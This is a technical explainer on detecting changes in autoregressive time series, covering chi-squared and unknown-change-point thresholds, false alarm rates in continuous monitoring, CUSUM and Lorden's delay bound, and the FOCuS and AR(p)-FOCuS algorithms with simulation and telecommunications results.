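A long record does not help if the number of parameters grows with it. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) illustrates this with an example from Neyman and Scott (1948). Observations come in pairs, and each pair has its own unknown mean. As the number of pairs grows, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance converges to half the true value.

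Ordinary regression theory gives a rough guide to how long the series must be, though it treats the past values as fixed, which is not quite right for a time series. With $p=2$ and $q=4$, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms would give about 10.5% with 50 values, 7% with 120 (the length of a typical response in Itkin's data) and 5.2% with 1,000.

### Thresholds and power

If $pq=2$, the chi-squared thresholds are 5.99 for 5% false alarms and 9.21 for 1%. If $pq=8$, they are 15.51 and 20.09.

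In the earlier example of 200 values and order 2, allowing the coefficients to vary reduced the residual variance by 7%, which gave $T=14.4$. If the coefficients can follow only straight lines, $pq=2$ and this value raises an alarm at either level, because only about one in 1,300 unchanging records would reach it. With four polynomials, $pq=8$ and the same value raises no alarm, because about 7% of unchanging records would reach it. The data are about 1,300 times as likely under the changing model in both cases, but a model with eight extra weights reaches that ratio by chance much more often than a model with two.

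After a change, $T$ approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. This is the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. Its noncentrality parameter $\lambda$ is the sum of the squared means, and the average of $T$ rises from $pq$ to $pq+\lambda$. For a first-order series whose coefficient $a_t$ varies slightly around its average $\bar a$,

$$\lambda \approx \frac{1}{1-\bar a^2}\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2$$

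If the coefficient drifts in a straight line from 0.65 to 0.35 over 1,000 values, $\lambda$ is 10. With a 5% threshold and one extra weight, the test detects the drift 89% of the time. If the same drift happens over 100 values, $\lambda$ is 1 and the test detects it about 17% of the time. The detection rate therefore depends on the size of the change and the length of the record, even though the false alarm rate is constant.

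Extra weights that capture none of the change leave $\lambda$ the same but raise the threshold. For the drift over 1,000 values, the chance of detection falls from 89% with one extra weight to 82% with two and 59% with eight. This explains why Rudoy and colleagues lost power in simulations when they used more lags or polynomials than the signal needed.

Adding polynomials can still increase power if they follow the change better. Suppose a first-order coefficient jumps nine tenths of the way through a record, and a model that followed the jump exactly would have $\lambda=20$. A straight line captures 27% of the variation, so its $\lambda$ is 5.4 and its power is about 64%. Four polynomials capture 82%, which raises $\lambda$ to 16.4 and the power to about 92%, even though the threshold is higher.

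### When the change time is unknown

Brandt's test fits one jump and takes the largest score over all candidate times. Rudoy and colleagues, citing Quandt's 1960 paper, state that this maximum has no chi-squared or other closed-form limit, and conclude that the lack of one rules out a test with a constant false alarm rate. Quandt had conjectured in 1958 that a statistic of this kind would follow a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. As Brazzale and Mameli recount, simulations with 20, 40 and 60 observations then showed that its distribution depended on the number of observations.

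A constant false alarm rate requires a limiting distribution free of unknown parameters, but it need not be chi-squared or have a simple formula. The conclusion of Rudoy and colleagues therefore does not follow. Statisticians had published two suitable results by 1995.

Wilks's theorem fails here because the change time cannot be identified from the data when nothing changes. If the parameters before and after the candidate time are equal, every candidate time gives the same model. The theorem also requires the likelihood to be a smooth function of the change time, which it is not.

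*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the limiting distribution of the largest score for a wide class of models. At any one candidate time, the score is approximately chi-squared. Scores at nearby times are correlated because they use mostly the same data. The correlation depends on where the two times fall in the record, not on the model's parameters. For a single parameter, the signed square roots of the scores at 40% and 50% of the way through the record have a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.25 for those at 20% and 80%. The distribution of the largest score therefore depends only on how many parameters may change and which part of the record the analyst searches.

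The search for a change point must exclude a fixed fraction of the record at each end. Andrews's (2003) correction to *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* gives thresholds based on 100,000 simulations.

| Candidate times | 2 parameters, 5% | 2 parameters, 1% | 8 parameters, 5% | 8 parameters, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One time, fixed in advance | 5.99 | 9.21 | 15.51 | 20.09 |
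| Middle 70% of the record | 11.72 | 15.56 | 23.82 | 28.55 |
| Middle 90% of the record | 12.80 | 16.57 | 25.20 | 29.89 |

The correction was needed because the thresholds for eight parameters in the 1993 table were too low. A researcher who used them for a 5% test and searched the middle 70% of the record would have had a false alarm rate of 8.4%.

Brandt's test with two lags allows three parameters to change: the two coefficients and the noise variance. In the earlier example of 200 values, its score for a change at the midpoint was 14.6. If the analyst had chosen the midpoint in advance, this score would exceed the 1% chi-squared threshold of 11.34. If 14.6 is instead the largest score among all possible change points in the middle 70% of the record, the thresholds are 14.13 for 5% and 18.07 for 1%, so it is only just significant at 5%.

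*Testing for a Change in the Parameter Values and Order* (Davis, Huang and Yao, 1995) tests for changes in autoregressive models without excluding a fixed fraction of the record at each end. The largest score then grows without limit as the record lengthens, because more candidate times become available near its ends. To stabilise the distribution, the paper subtracts one quantity that depends on the record's length and divides by another. The distribution of the rescaled score approaches the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many random values, provided the noise has a finite fourth moment. This condition excludes noise with very frequent extreme values. The paper also gives a version for changes in the coefficients, the noise variance or the order. Its limiting distribution requires the noise to have a third moment of zero, as any symmetric distribution with a finite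 third moment does.

To leading order, the largest score grows as $2\ln\ln N$, which is 3.9 for a thousand observations and only 5.3 for a million. Its distribution approaches the Gumbel limit similarly slowly, so even long records can be far from it. Shi, Gallagher and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Single and Multiple Changepoint Techniques for Time Series Data*, measured the effect on tests for a shift in the mean by simulating 10,000 first-order autoregressive series of 1,000 values for each coefficient. The likelihood ratio test with a Gumbel threshold gave far fewer than the intended 5% of false alarms for most coefficients, but far more for one. They report that the version that excludes times near the ends also performed poorly. Only a test based on squared running sums of the residuals kept its false alarm rate under control for every coefficient.

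Those simulations concern a change in the mean, so they do not measure the error of Brandt's test, but they give reason to distrust either limit for the 100-sample records on which Rudoy and colleagues compared the tests. A safer threshold would come from simulating unchanging series of the same length from the fitted AR($p$) model and recording the largest score in each. The simulated noise can have any variance, because the score does not depend on the units.

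A single threshold for every candidate time can also spread false alarms unevenly over the record. In *Changepoint Detection for Dependent Gaussian Sequences*, Ellens, Kuhn and colleagues (2013) let the threshold vary with the candidate time, so that a false alarm is about equally likely at each one. Their method allows for correlated observations, but the analyst has to specify the distributions before and after the change, whereas the thresholds of Andrews and of Davis and colleagues hold over unknown parameters.

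### Do steady vowels move?

Rudoy and colleagues' speech recordings allow a partial check of the chi-squared theory on real data. They used ten lags and four polynomials, so an unchanging sound should give an average $T$ of 40, with a standard deviation of about 9. The 5% threshold is 55.8 and the 1% threshold is 63.7.

| Simple vowel | Average $T$ | Diphthong group | Average $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
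| "bet" | 67.5 | "boat" | 134.1 |
| "bit" | 60.5 | "boy" | 302.4 |
| "bat" | 94.6 | "bite" | 187.4 |
| "but" | 63.8 | "bait" | 130.6 |
| "book" | 58.9 | "bout" | 161.6 |
| "about" (first vowel) | 32.1 | "bird" | 133.0 |

Rudoy and colleagues confirmed the gap between the two groups with a significance test, but that test does not show that the thresholds are right. Five of the six simple vowels have averages above the 5% threshold, so a test at that level would typically report a change in a sound that textbooks describe as steady. Chance cannot explain these high averages, because the average over as few as a thousand unchanging recordings would almost certainly lie between 39 and 41.

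The vowels may really be changing, because they came from spoken sentences, in which the tongue and lips are still moving away from one consonant when they begin moving towards the next. The vowel in "bat" also tends to last longer than the other five, and for a given pattern of movement $\lambda$ grows with the length of the recording. If most simple vowels vary somewhat, we would therefore expect the vowel in "bat" to have a high average $\lambda$.

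The average for the first vowel of "about" is below 40, even though a change in the coefficients should raise $T$ and, according to the regression theory used above, so should short recordings. Some assumption of the model must therefore be wrong for this vowel, most likely the assumption that the noise is random and independent. In ordinary speech, the vocal folds supply a burst of energy once per cycle. Each burst tends to arrive after the vibrations from the last one have partly died away, so the largest prediction errors coincide with small past values and have little influence on the estimated coefficients. This would make $T$ smaller than the theory predicts.

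Rudoy and colleagues isolated the effect of voicing with a synthetic vowel with fixed resonances. $T$ exceeded the 1% threshold when the recording covered less than one cycle of the vocal folds, but settled below the median for an unchanging series when it covered more than two. A whispered version, made by passing white noise through the same resonances, showed no such trend. Voicing can therefore cause false alarms in very short recordings, but most vowels last several cycles, so it probably doesn't account for averages of 59 to 95.

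Comparing recordings of the same vowel with different durations would help separate the two explanations. The excess of $T$ over 40 should keep growing with duration if the vocal tract moves throughout the vowel, but level off if the sound is steady and only the noise model is wrong. The published averages combine all durations, so they can't be used for this comparison. Real movement probably explains most of the high values, but the first vowel of "about" shows that the chi-squared thresholds are not accurate for voiced speech. The true false alarm rate can't be measured from these recordings because nobody knows which vowels were steady.

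## What happens to the false alarm rate when the test runs without end?

The chi-squared threshold of the previous section limits the probability of a false alarm in a single test on a finished record. An operator monitoring an AI service repeats the test as data arrive, and each repetition can raise another false alarm. A test with a 1% false alarm probability that runs every minute gives an average of 14.4 false alarms a day. If each test uses the latest hour of data, successive tests share most of their values and the false alarms come in bursts, but the average number of minutes with a false alarm is still 14.4 a day.

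Suppose the operator tracks 100 series, such as response length and correction rate for different groups of users, and will accept one false alarm a year across all of them. One test per series per minute makes 52.6 million tests a year, so the probability of a false alarm on each test can be at most one in 52.6 million. For a statistic with two degrees of freedom, this raises the chi-squared threshold from 9.21, the value for a 1% false alarm probability per test, to 35.6.

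The large-sample approximation is least reliable this far into the tail. For the test of coefficients that follow straight lines, with two lags and records of 50 values, ordinary regression theory with normal noise shows that a threshold of 9.21 gives 1.5% false alarms instead of 1%. A threshold of 35.6 gives 4.4 times the intended number, so the operator would see more than four false alarms a year instead of one. With records of 1,000 values, the excess at the higher threshold is only 7%. Noise that produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution does can cause a larger error, because the false alarm rate depends on events that occur once in millions of tests.

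### Average run length

Let $\tau$ be the time of a detector's first alarm. The average run length is the mean of $\tau$ when nothing changes. If every test has the same probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm, given that none has occurred before, the average run length is $1/\alpha$. The 1% test therefore runs for 100 minutes on average before its first false alarm. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, sets thresholds using this relation.

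The time to the first false alarm varies widely around its average. If the probability of a false alarm is the same at every step, a detector with an average run length of one year has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within the year and an 8% chance within the first month.

A stricter designer might limit the probability that the detector ever raises a false alarm. Tartakovsky, in *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems*, points out that a detector can't keep this probability below 1 and also have a finite average run length before a false alarm. If the average is finite, a false alarm is certain to come eventually, because any chance of never raising one would make the average infinite.

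The standard detectors with a constant threshold have a finite average run length, so they eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. To keep the probability of ever raising one below 1, the threshold has to rise with time, which makes later changes slower to detect. Tartakovsky cites a result that the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. For a service that will run for years, it is usually better to accept an occasional false alarm and fix the average run length. One can also fix the probability of a false alarm over a set number of observations. A 1% probability over a million observations corresponds to an average run length of roughly 100 million observations.

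### The CUSUM

Suppose the residuals have variance 1, and a change would move their mean from 0 to a known value $\mu_1$. Each residual $r_t$ adds $\mu_1(r_t - \mu_1/2)$ to the log-likelihood ratio. Since the start of the change is unknown, the detector needs the largest sum over all possible starting times:

$$g_n = \max_{0\le s\le n}\ \sum_{t=s+1}^{n} \mu_1\left(r_t - \frac{\mu_1}{2}\right)$$

The sum for $s=n$ has no terms and equals zero. Page noticed that the detector need not recompute all these sums. A new observation adds the same amount to every earlier sum, so the best of them stays the best unless it falls below zero. This gives the CUSUM recursion:

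$$g_n = \max\left\{0,\ g_{n-1} + \mu_1\left(r_n - \frac{\mu_1}{2}\right)\right\}$$

With $\mu_1=1$ and residuals of 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.4, the CUSUM is 0, 0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4. The detector stores only the latest CUSUM value and raises an alarm when that value reaches a threshold $h$.

The same recursion works for dependent data if each step adds the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation given the past ones. If the coefficient of an AR(1) series changes from 0.9 to 0.5 and the noise variance stays at 1, each step adds half of the amount by which the old model's squared residual exceeds the new model's. In *Change detection for finite dimensional Gaussian linear systems*, Gerencsér, Prosdocimi and Vágó analysed this kind of CUSUM for a broad class of systems with known dynamics before and after the change. They proved that, when nothing changes, the fraction of time the CUSUM statistic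 spends above the threshold falls at least exponentially as the threshold rises.

A threshold of $h=\ln A$ guarantees an average run length of at least $A$. This follows from a betting argument in which a gambler stakes £1 at every step on a change starting at that moment. Each later observation multiplies the value of the stake by its likelihood ratio. When nothing has changed, that ratio averages 1, so the game is fair. At the first alarm, the expected total value of the stakes therefore equals the expected number of pounds staked, which is the average run length. The stake placed at the best starting time is worth at least $e^h=A$ pounds by then, so the average run length is at least $A$.

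A threshold of 13.8 is enough for an average run length of a million. This is cautious, because the argument includes only one of the stakes. With $\mu_1=1$, the actual average run length is about 6.4 million by a standard approximation.

### Lorden's bound on the delay

After the change, the CUSUM rises by an average of $I$ per observation. This is the information rate, measured in nats, the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural. To reach the threshold takes about

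$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln A}{I}$$

observations. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proved that no detector with an average run length of at least $A$ can do better, to leading order, when $A$ is large. Much of Lorden's early work on change detection came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*.

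The limit follows from a rough argument. Suppose a detector usually raises the alarm within $m$ observations of a change. By then the data are typically about $e^{mI}$ times as likely under the changed model as under the unchanged one. Unchanged data will look like this in any given stretch of $m$ observations with a probability of roughly $e^{-mI}$, so the detector would raise a false alarm about once in $m e^{mI}$ observations. $mI$ must be at least about $\ln A$ for the average interval between false alarms to be at least $A$.

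The table applies the formula to one observation per minute. The residuals and noise have variance 1 before each change.

| Change | Information rate | Delay, one false alarm a day | Delay, one a year | Delay, one a year across 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of residuals rises by 1 | 0.50 | 15 | 26 | 36 |
| Mean of residuals rises by 0.5 | 0.125 | 58 | 105 | 142 |
| AR(1) coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.11 | 68 | 123 | 167 |
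| AR(1) coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.42 | 17 | 31 | 42 |
| Standard deviation of noise doubles | 0.81 | 9 | 16 | 22 |

Making false alarms much rarer lengthens the detection delay only modestly. Going from one a day to one a year less than doubles it. Watching 100 series instead of one adds $\ln 100$, or 4.6, to the threshold. The size of the change affects the delay much more, since halving a shift in the mean quadruples the delay.

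The test detects a rise in the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.9 about four times as quickly as a fall from 0.9 to 0.5. A wrong coefficient causes larger prediction errors when the past values it multiplies are large, and the series varies more widely when the coefficient is 0.9.

Lorden's measure of delay takes the worst case over all change times and all possible data before the change. Sun and Zou (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection in Autoregressive Models*, write it as

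$$\sup_{t_0}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathrm{E}_{t_0}\!\left[(\tau-t_0)^+ \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t_0-1}\right]$$

where $t_0$ is the change time and the essential supremum is the worst case over earlier data, ignoring cases of probability zero. For the CUSUM, the worst case is a sum of exactly zero when the change arrives. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) describes this measure as pessimistic, because the sum will often have been above zero already.

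Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for independent data, at every average run length. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts how Tze Leung Lai extended the theory in 1998 to dependent data, for which the CUSUM is optimal to leading order. The main condition is that the log-likelihood ratio per observation converges after the change to a positive constant, the information rate. This holds when one stable autoregressive process changes to another. It is harder to prove when noise hides the autoregressive series, but Sun and Zou proved it for a disturbance that appears in previously independent measurements.

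### When the size of the change is unknown

A CUSUM designed for the wrong change can miss the one that occurs. If it is designed for a shift in the mean to $\mu_1$ but the mean moves to $\mu$, each observation adds $\mu_1(\mu-\mu_1/2)$ on average. This average is negative when the true shift is less than half the one it was designed for, so the CUSUM keeps returning to zero.

The generalised likelihood ratio avoids the guess by fitting the size of the shift as well as its starting time. For residuals with variance 1, the statistic from the opening section is

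$$G_n = \max_{0\le s<n}\ \frac{(r_{s+1}+\dots+r_n)^2}{2(n-s)}$$

No single recursion gives this maximum, because the best starting time depends on the size of the shift. A direct calculation checks every earlier time at every step, so the millionth observation requires a million comparisons. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) introduces FOCuS, an algorithm that discards almost all of those times without changing the answer.

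The algorithm runs Page's recursion for all shift sizes at once. Each candidate starting time $s$ has a score that depends on the size $\mu$:

$$\mu\,(S_n - S_s) - \frac{(n-s)\,\mu^2}{2}$$

Here $S_n$ is the running total of the residuals. Each candidate starting time gives a parabola in $\mu$. At any given $\mu$, a new observation adds the same amount to every candidate's parabola, so the differences between candidates never change. If some other candidate beats a starting time at each value of $\mu$, this will remain true after every later observation, and the algorithm can delete that starting time.

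The surviving candidates are the points where a string pulled tight underneath a plot of the running total against time would bend. Only these points can be the best start of an upward shift. If the values are independent and there is no change, the expected number of such points after $n$ observations is at most $\ln n + 1$, which is less than 15 for a million observations. The 2021 implementation processed a million observations in under a second on an ordinary computer.

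Romano and colleagues compared FOCuS with a bank of ten CUSUMs, each tuned to a different shift, with both methods set to an average run length of a million. When the true shift matched one of the ten, the bank detected it slightly sooner, because testing fewer shift sizes allowed a lower threshold. For other shifts, FOCuS could be substantially faster. With 20 CUSUMs, the difference was small. Moving-window averages did noticeably worse than either method, even with 20 window lengths. An analyst who roughly knows which changes are likely therefore loses little by running a modest bank of CUSUMs.

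### A jump in a series with autoregressive noise

FOCuS assumes independent noise. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, by Yuntang Fan, Paul Fearnhead, Idris Eckley and Gaetano Romano, extends it to AR($p$)-FOCuS, which detects jumps in the mean of a series with AR($p$) noise. AR($p$)-FOCuS takes the noise coefficients $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_p$ as fixed and does not look for changes in them, so it complements the test of Rudoy and colleagues.

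The first step filters out the autocorrelation:

$$y_t = x_t - \rho_1 x_{t-1} - \dots - \rho_p x_{t-p}$$

When nothing changes and the mean is zero, the filtered values $y_t$ are independent noise. Ordinary FOCuS does not quite fit them, though, because a jump in $x_t$ does not produce a simple jump in $y_t$. Suppose the mean of $x_t$ jumps by $\mu$ after time $\tau$. The first filtered value after the jump moves by the full $\mu$, because the filter subtracts only values from before the jump. The second moves by $(1-\rho_1)\mu$ and the third by $(1-\rho_1-\rho_2)\mu$. From the $(p+1)$th value onwards, the shift stays at $(1-\rho_1-\dots-\rho_p)\mu$.

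For an AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.95, the filtered mean differs from its pre-change value by $\mu$ at the first observation after the change and by $0.05\mu$ at every later one. For one of the AR(3) series in the paper's simulations, with coefficients 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1, the differences are $\mu$, $0.3\mu$, 0 and, from then on, $0.1\mu$.

Writing $v_j\mu$ for the shift in the $j$-th filtered value after the jump, and taking the noise variance as 1, twice the log-likelihood ratio for a jump after time $\tau$ is

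$$\frac{\left(\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{n} v_{t-\tau}\,y_t\right)^2}{\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{n} v_{t-\tau}^2}$$

once $\mu$ takes its best value. Ordinary FOCuS on the filtered data uses the same formula with every $v_j$ equal to 1, so it dilutes the large first value with the small ones that follow. The table shows the scores for a jump of 5 with a coefficient of 0.95 and a known mean before the jump, leaving out the contribution of noise.

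| Observations since the jump | AR($p$)-FOCuS | Ordinary FOCuS on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 25.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 31.2 | 8.9 |
| 500 | 56.2 | 33.7 |

AR($p$)-FOCuS would reach a threshold of 30 after about 80 observations, and the ordinary version would reach it after about 440. In *focus and focus-cpt*, a paper on software that includes both methods, Romano, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for the loss of power just after a change.

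Ordinary FOCuS on the filtered data is the right test for a different change, a shift in the mean of the noise term, which moves all later residuals equally. The right method for an AI service therefore depends on how the change enters the measurements. An update that adds a fixed notice to every response makes the average response length jump at once. A fall in quality gradually lowers a series that is a slowly adapting average of user ratings.

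The altered shape of the jump also complicates the pruning. The difference between the scores of two candidate times keeps changing until both times are more than $p$ steps in the past. AR($p$)-FOCuS therefore keeps the latest $p$ candidates whatever their scores and prunes only the older ones. In simulations without a change, Fan and colleagues found that the average number of candidates stayed close to $\ln n$ and that the strength of the autocorrelation had little effect on it. When the mean before the jump is unknown, the algorithm fits it as well, and the same kind of pruning still works.

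### Thresholds from simulation

As with Brandt's test, the search over starting times rules out a chi-squared threshold. Ross examined the problem for independent normal data in which both the mean and the variance may change. When nothing has changed, the doubled log-likelihood ratio at one candidate time in the middle of a long record averages 2, the mean of a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom. It averages 3.9 when one segment has only two observations, however long the other is. An analyst monitoring a stream can't exclude these short segments, because a new change first appears in the latest few observations.

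Ross divides each score by its exact average, which removes most of the distortion, and finds the thresholds from two million simulated sequences. For an average run length of 500, the threshold settles at about 16.4, compared with 12.4 for a single chi-squared test with a false alarm probability of one in 500.

Shifting or rescaling the data leaves Ross's statistic unchanged, so one table of these thresholds gives a constant false alarm rate whatever the mean and variance. The rate still depends on the autoregressive coefficients, as it does in a finished record. An average run length calculated for a coefficient of 0.5 may be wrong for a series whose coefficient is 0.9. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, observes that most research specifies the false alarm frequency for a single given pre-change distribution.

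In practice, users can simulate a threshold for each series. The software paper does this for an upward shift in independent normal data. It simulates 500 unchanging sequences of 100,000 values, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at 31.2, the value that only 1% of those scores exceed. A test at each step with no search over starting times would need a threshold of about 27. Only five of the 500 sequences exceed 31.2, so the actual false alarm probability could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, and a careful user would simulate more sequences.

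For autoregressive data, errors in the estimated coefficients also affect the false alarm rate. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.94, a typical error for a reference period of 1,000 observations. The filter then leaves some autocorrelation behind, which multiplies the score over long stretches by about 1.44. A threshold of 30 therefore acts like a threshold of 21, and a false alarm on any one long stretch becomes about a hundred times as likely.

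Fan and colleagues allow for this by repeating the estimation inside the simulation. They fit an AR($p$) model to a reference period of $N_0$ observations and use it to simulate many series of length $N_0+N$ with no change. In each series, they re-estimate the coefficients and noise variance from the first $N_0$ values, run the detector with those estimates on the remaining $N$, and record the highest score. They set the threshold so that a chosen fraction of these scores, such as 1%, exceeds it. A short reference period gives a higher threshold because the simulated runs include the same kind of estimation error as the real one.

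This controls the false alarm probability on average over possible reference periods, but not for the particular reference period the operator has. An operator with an unlucky estimate will see more false alarms for as long as that estimate stays in use. The simulation also treats the fitted model as correct, so it can't correct for a model order that is too low or a noise distribution of the wrong shape.

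### Results on simulated noise

Fan and colleagues compared AR($p$)-FOCuS with ordinary FOCuS on the raw data and on the filtered data. They simulated 100 streams for each setting, each with 10,000 observations and a jump of 5 halfway through. The noise followed an AR(1) process with a coefficient from 0.2 to 0.95, an AR(2) process or an AR(3) process. They set all thresholds by simulation to give a 5% chance of a false alarm over 10,000 observations.

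When all three methods had the true coefficients, they performed about equally well in weakly correlated noise. As the correlation grew, AR($p$)-FOCuS detected the jump faster than the other two by a growing margin. Ordinary FOCuS on raw data ignores the autocorrelation, so it needed a much higher simulated threshold to keep its false alarm rate, which led to longer delays.

With estimated coefficients, the ranking depended on the length of the reference period. When the period was short and the autocorrelation strong, AR($p$)-FOCuS did worse than ordinary FOCuS on the raw data. As the period grew, AR($p$)-FOCuS overtook both alternatives and approached the performance it had with the true coefficients. In the example above, the lasting shift in the filtered mean is only 5% of the jump, so an error of 0.01 in the coefficient changes the shift by a fifth. This may be why strong autocorrelation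 requires so much reference data.

Whether to treat the old mean as known also depends on the length of the reference period. When the reference period had fewer observations than the 5,000 that preceded the jump, the version that kept estimating the mean from the stream did much better, but a long enough reference period reversed the ranking. A mean estimated from 1,000 independent residuals is typically wrong by 0.03. If a detector treats this estimate as exact, the error has the same effect as a small permanent shift, and the detector's score would reach 30 after about 30,000 observations.

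Fan and colleagues studied the choice of order by fitting models of order 1, 2, 3 and 5, with the reference period fixed at 4,000 observations. Setting the order too high reduced power slightly, but setting it too low reduced power much more. Choosing the order automatically with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra coefficients, worked almost as well as knowing the true order.

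Another test ran the detector on independent noise but set it to assume autocorrelation. For a jump of 0.5, the detection rate fell to nearly zero even at moderate assumed coefficients, because the filter removed most of the lasting shift when no filtering was needed. A jump of 5 remained easy to detect even with an assumed coefficient of 0.9, because the first filtered value was large enough by itself. A detector can therefore pass a test with large artificial jumps and still miss nearly all small ones.

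### Results on telecommunications data

Fan and colleagues then applied the three methods to three datasets of network device measurements from an industrial partner, each with about 800,000 observations. They estimated the noise model from 1,000 observations, set thresholds for a 1% chance of a false alarm over a million observations, and restarted each detector after every alarm.

To compare speed, they treated two methods as having found the same change if their estimated times for it were within ten observations of each other, and they measured each delay from the earlier estimate. The table gives the number of changes each method found, then the average delays of ordinary FOCuS and AR($p$)-FOCuS on the changes both found. The last column gives the delay of ordinary FOCuS on filtered data, for changes it shared with AR($p$)-FOCuS.

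| Dataset | Changes, raw data | Changes, filtered data | Changes, AR($p$)-FOCuS | Delay, raw data | Delay, AR($p$)-FOCuS | Delay, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 3,100 | 4,030 | 29.3 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,672 | 2,697 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,519 | 2,890 | 42.0 | 6.4 | 9.8 |

AR($p$)-FOCuS was much faster than ordinary FOCuS on raw data, and at least as fast as the version on filtered data. Many of the disturbances were brief drops followed by a recovery. Ordinary FOCuS on raw data consistently missed the recovery when the drop was short and small, which partly explains its lower count.

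The data did not record when faults occurred, so the counts do not show which method was most accurate. AR($p$)-FOCuS found 4,030 changes in the first dataset, about one every 200 observations. If the noise model is right, nearly all of them must be real, because the threshold keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole dataset below 1%. But the model was estimated from 1,000 observations, and there would also be many alarms if its coefficients did not hold for the other 799,000 or if the noise had unusual extremes.

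The short delays leave the same doubt, because a detector that raises an alarm within two observations is responding mainly to one very large filtered value, which could be an outlier. Matching changes between detectors doesn't remove this problem, since one outlier can trigger two detectors at the same time. Maintenance logs, or artificial jumps added to quiet stretches of the data, could have shown whether the 930 extra changes that AR($p$)-FOCuS found in the first dataset came from greater power or more false alarms.

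## Which departures from the model spoil the false alarm rate, and what repairs it?

The thousands of alarms in the telecommunications data could be false if the noise differed from the fitted model. A test for a shift in the mean shows how much damage a wrong model can do. Take the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.9, and suppose an analyst treats its values as independent. Values $h$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^h$. By a formula that Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2022), in *Detecting A Single Change-point*, give for correlated noise, the average of $m$ values has a variance of about

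$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{m}\left(1+2\sum_{h\ge 1}0.9^h\right)=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{m}\cdot\frac{1+0.9}{1-0.9}=19\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of a single value. Independent values would give $\sigma_x^2/m$, so the true standard error is $\sqrt{19}$, or 4.4, times the one the analyst uses. A 5% test for a change at a time fixed in advance raises an alarm when the averages before and after that time differ by more than 1.96 of the analyst's standard errors. That is only 0.45 true standard errors, and an unchanging series exceeds it about 65% of the time.

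Negative autocorrelation has the opposite effect. With a coefficient of −0.5, the factor is one third. The same test then raises a false alarm in fewer than one in a thousand records, but it misses changes it should find.

### Estimating the long-run variance

The quantity $19\sigma_x^2$ is the long-run variance of the series. Using it in place of $\sigma_x^2$ restores the false alarm rate, but the analyst has to estimate it. One way is to cut the series into blocks, add up the values in each block, and divide the average squared deviation of these sums by the block length. The blocks must be longer than the memory of the series.

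*Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013) reports simulations of this using AR(1) series of 200 values with no change, with 4,000 series for each coefficient. The table gives the percentage of series in which a test at the 5% level for a mean shift at an unknown time raised a false alarm.

| Coefficient | No correction | Blocks of 9 values | Adaptive blocks |
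|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.8 | 91.5 | 10.6 | 4.0 |

The adaptive rule lengthens the blocks when neighbouring values are more strongly correlated, to about 16 values for a coefficient of 0.8.

With a coefficient of 0.9, the corrected test needs 19 times as many observations to detect a given shift as it would in independent noise of the same variance. Filtering out the autocorrelation would not do better over a long stretch, because the filter leaves only a tenth of the shift. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* reports that AR($p$)-FOCuS detects large jumps quickly. This speed comes from the first value after the jump.

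A real change in the mean also inflates the estimate of the long-run variance, which makes the change harder to detect. Suppose independent noise with variance 1 has a mean that jumps by 2 halfway through the record. Neighbouring values then have a correlation of 0.5 over the whole record, and fitting an AR(1) model gives a long-run variance of 6 instead of 1. In *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025), a standard test reported autocorrelation in all 1,000 simulated series, although the series had only frequent mean shifts and no autocorrelation. Each series had 10,000 values. Even the estimator in *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) became less accurate as the shifts grew.

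The simplest remedy is to estimate the correlation from a stretch without changes. In one simulation in *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020), the estimated coefficient was 0.60 from the whole record and 0.42 from its second half. Using the lower value raised the highest test score from 3.32 to 4.85.

Another common remedy is to estimate the noise variance from the differences between neighbouring values, because a jump affects only one difference. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz warn that this fails when the noise is autocorrelated. With an autocorrelation coefficient of 0.9, the estimate is a tenth of the true variance, and the false alarm rate of the uncorrected test rises from 65% to about 89%.

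Self-normalised tests avoid estimating the long-run variance. Shao and Zhang's 2010 version takes the difference between the averages before and after a candidate change time, then divides it by a measure of how far the running total strays from a straight line within each segment. Both quantities are proportional to the unknown long-run standard deviation, so it cancels. The denominator remains random however long the record is, and the threshold accounts for this.

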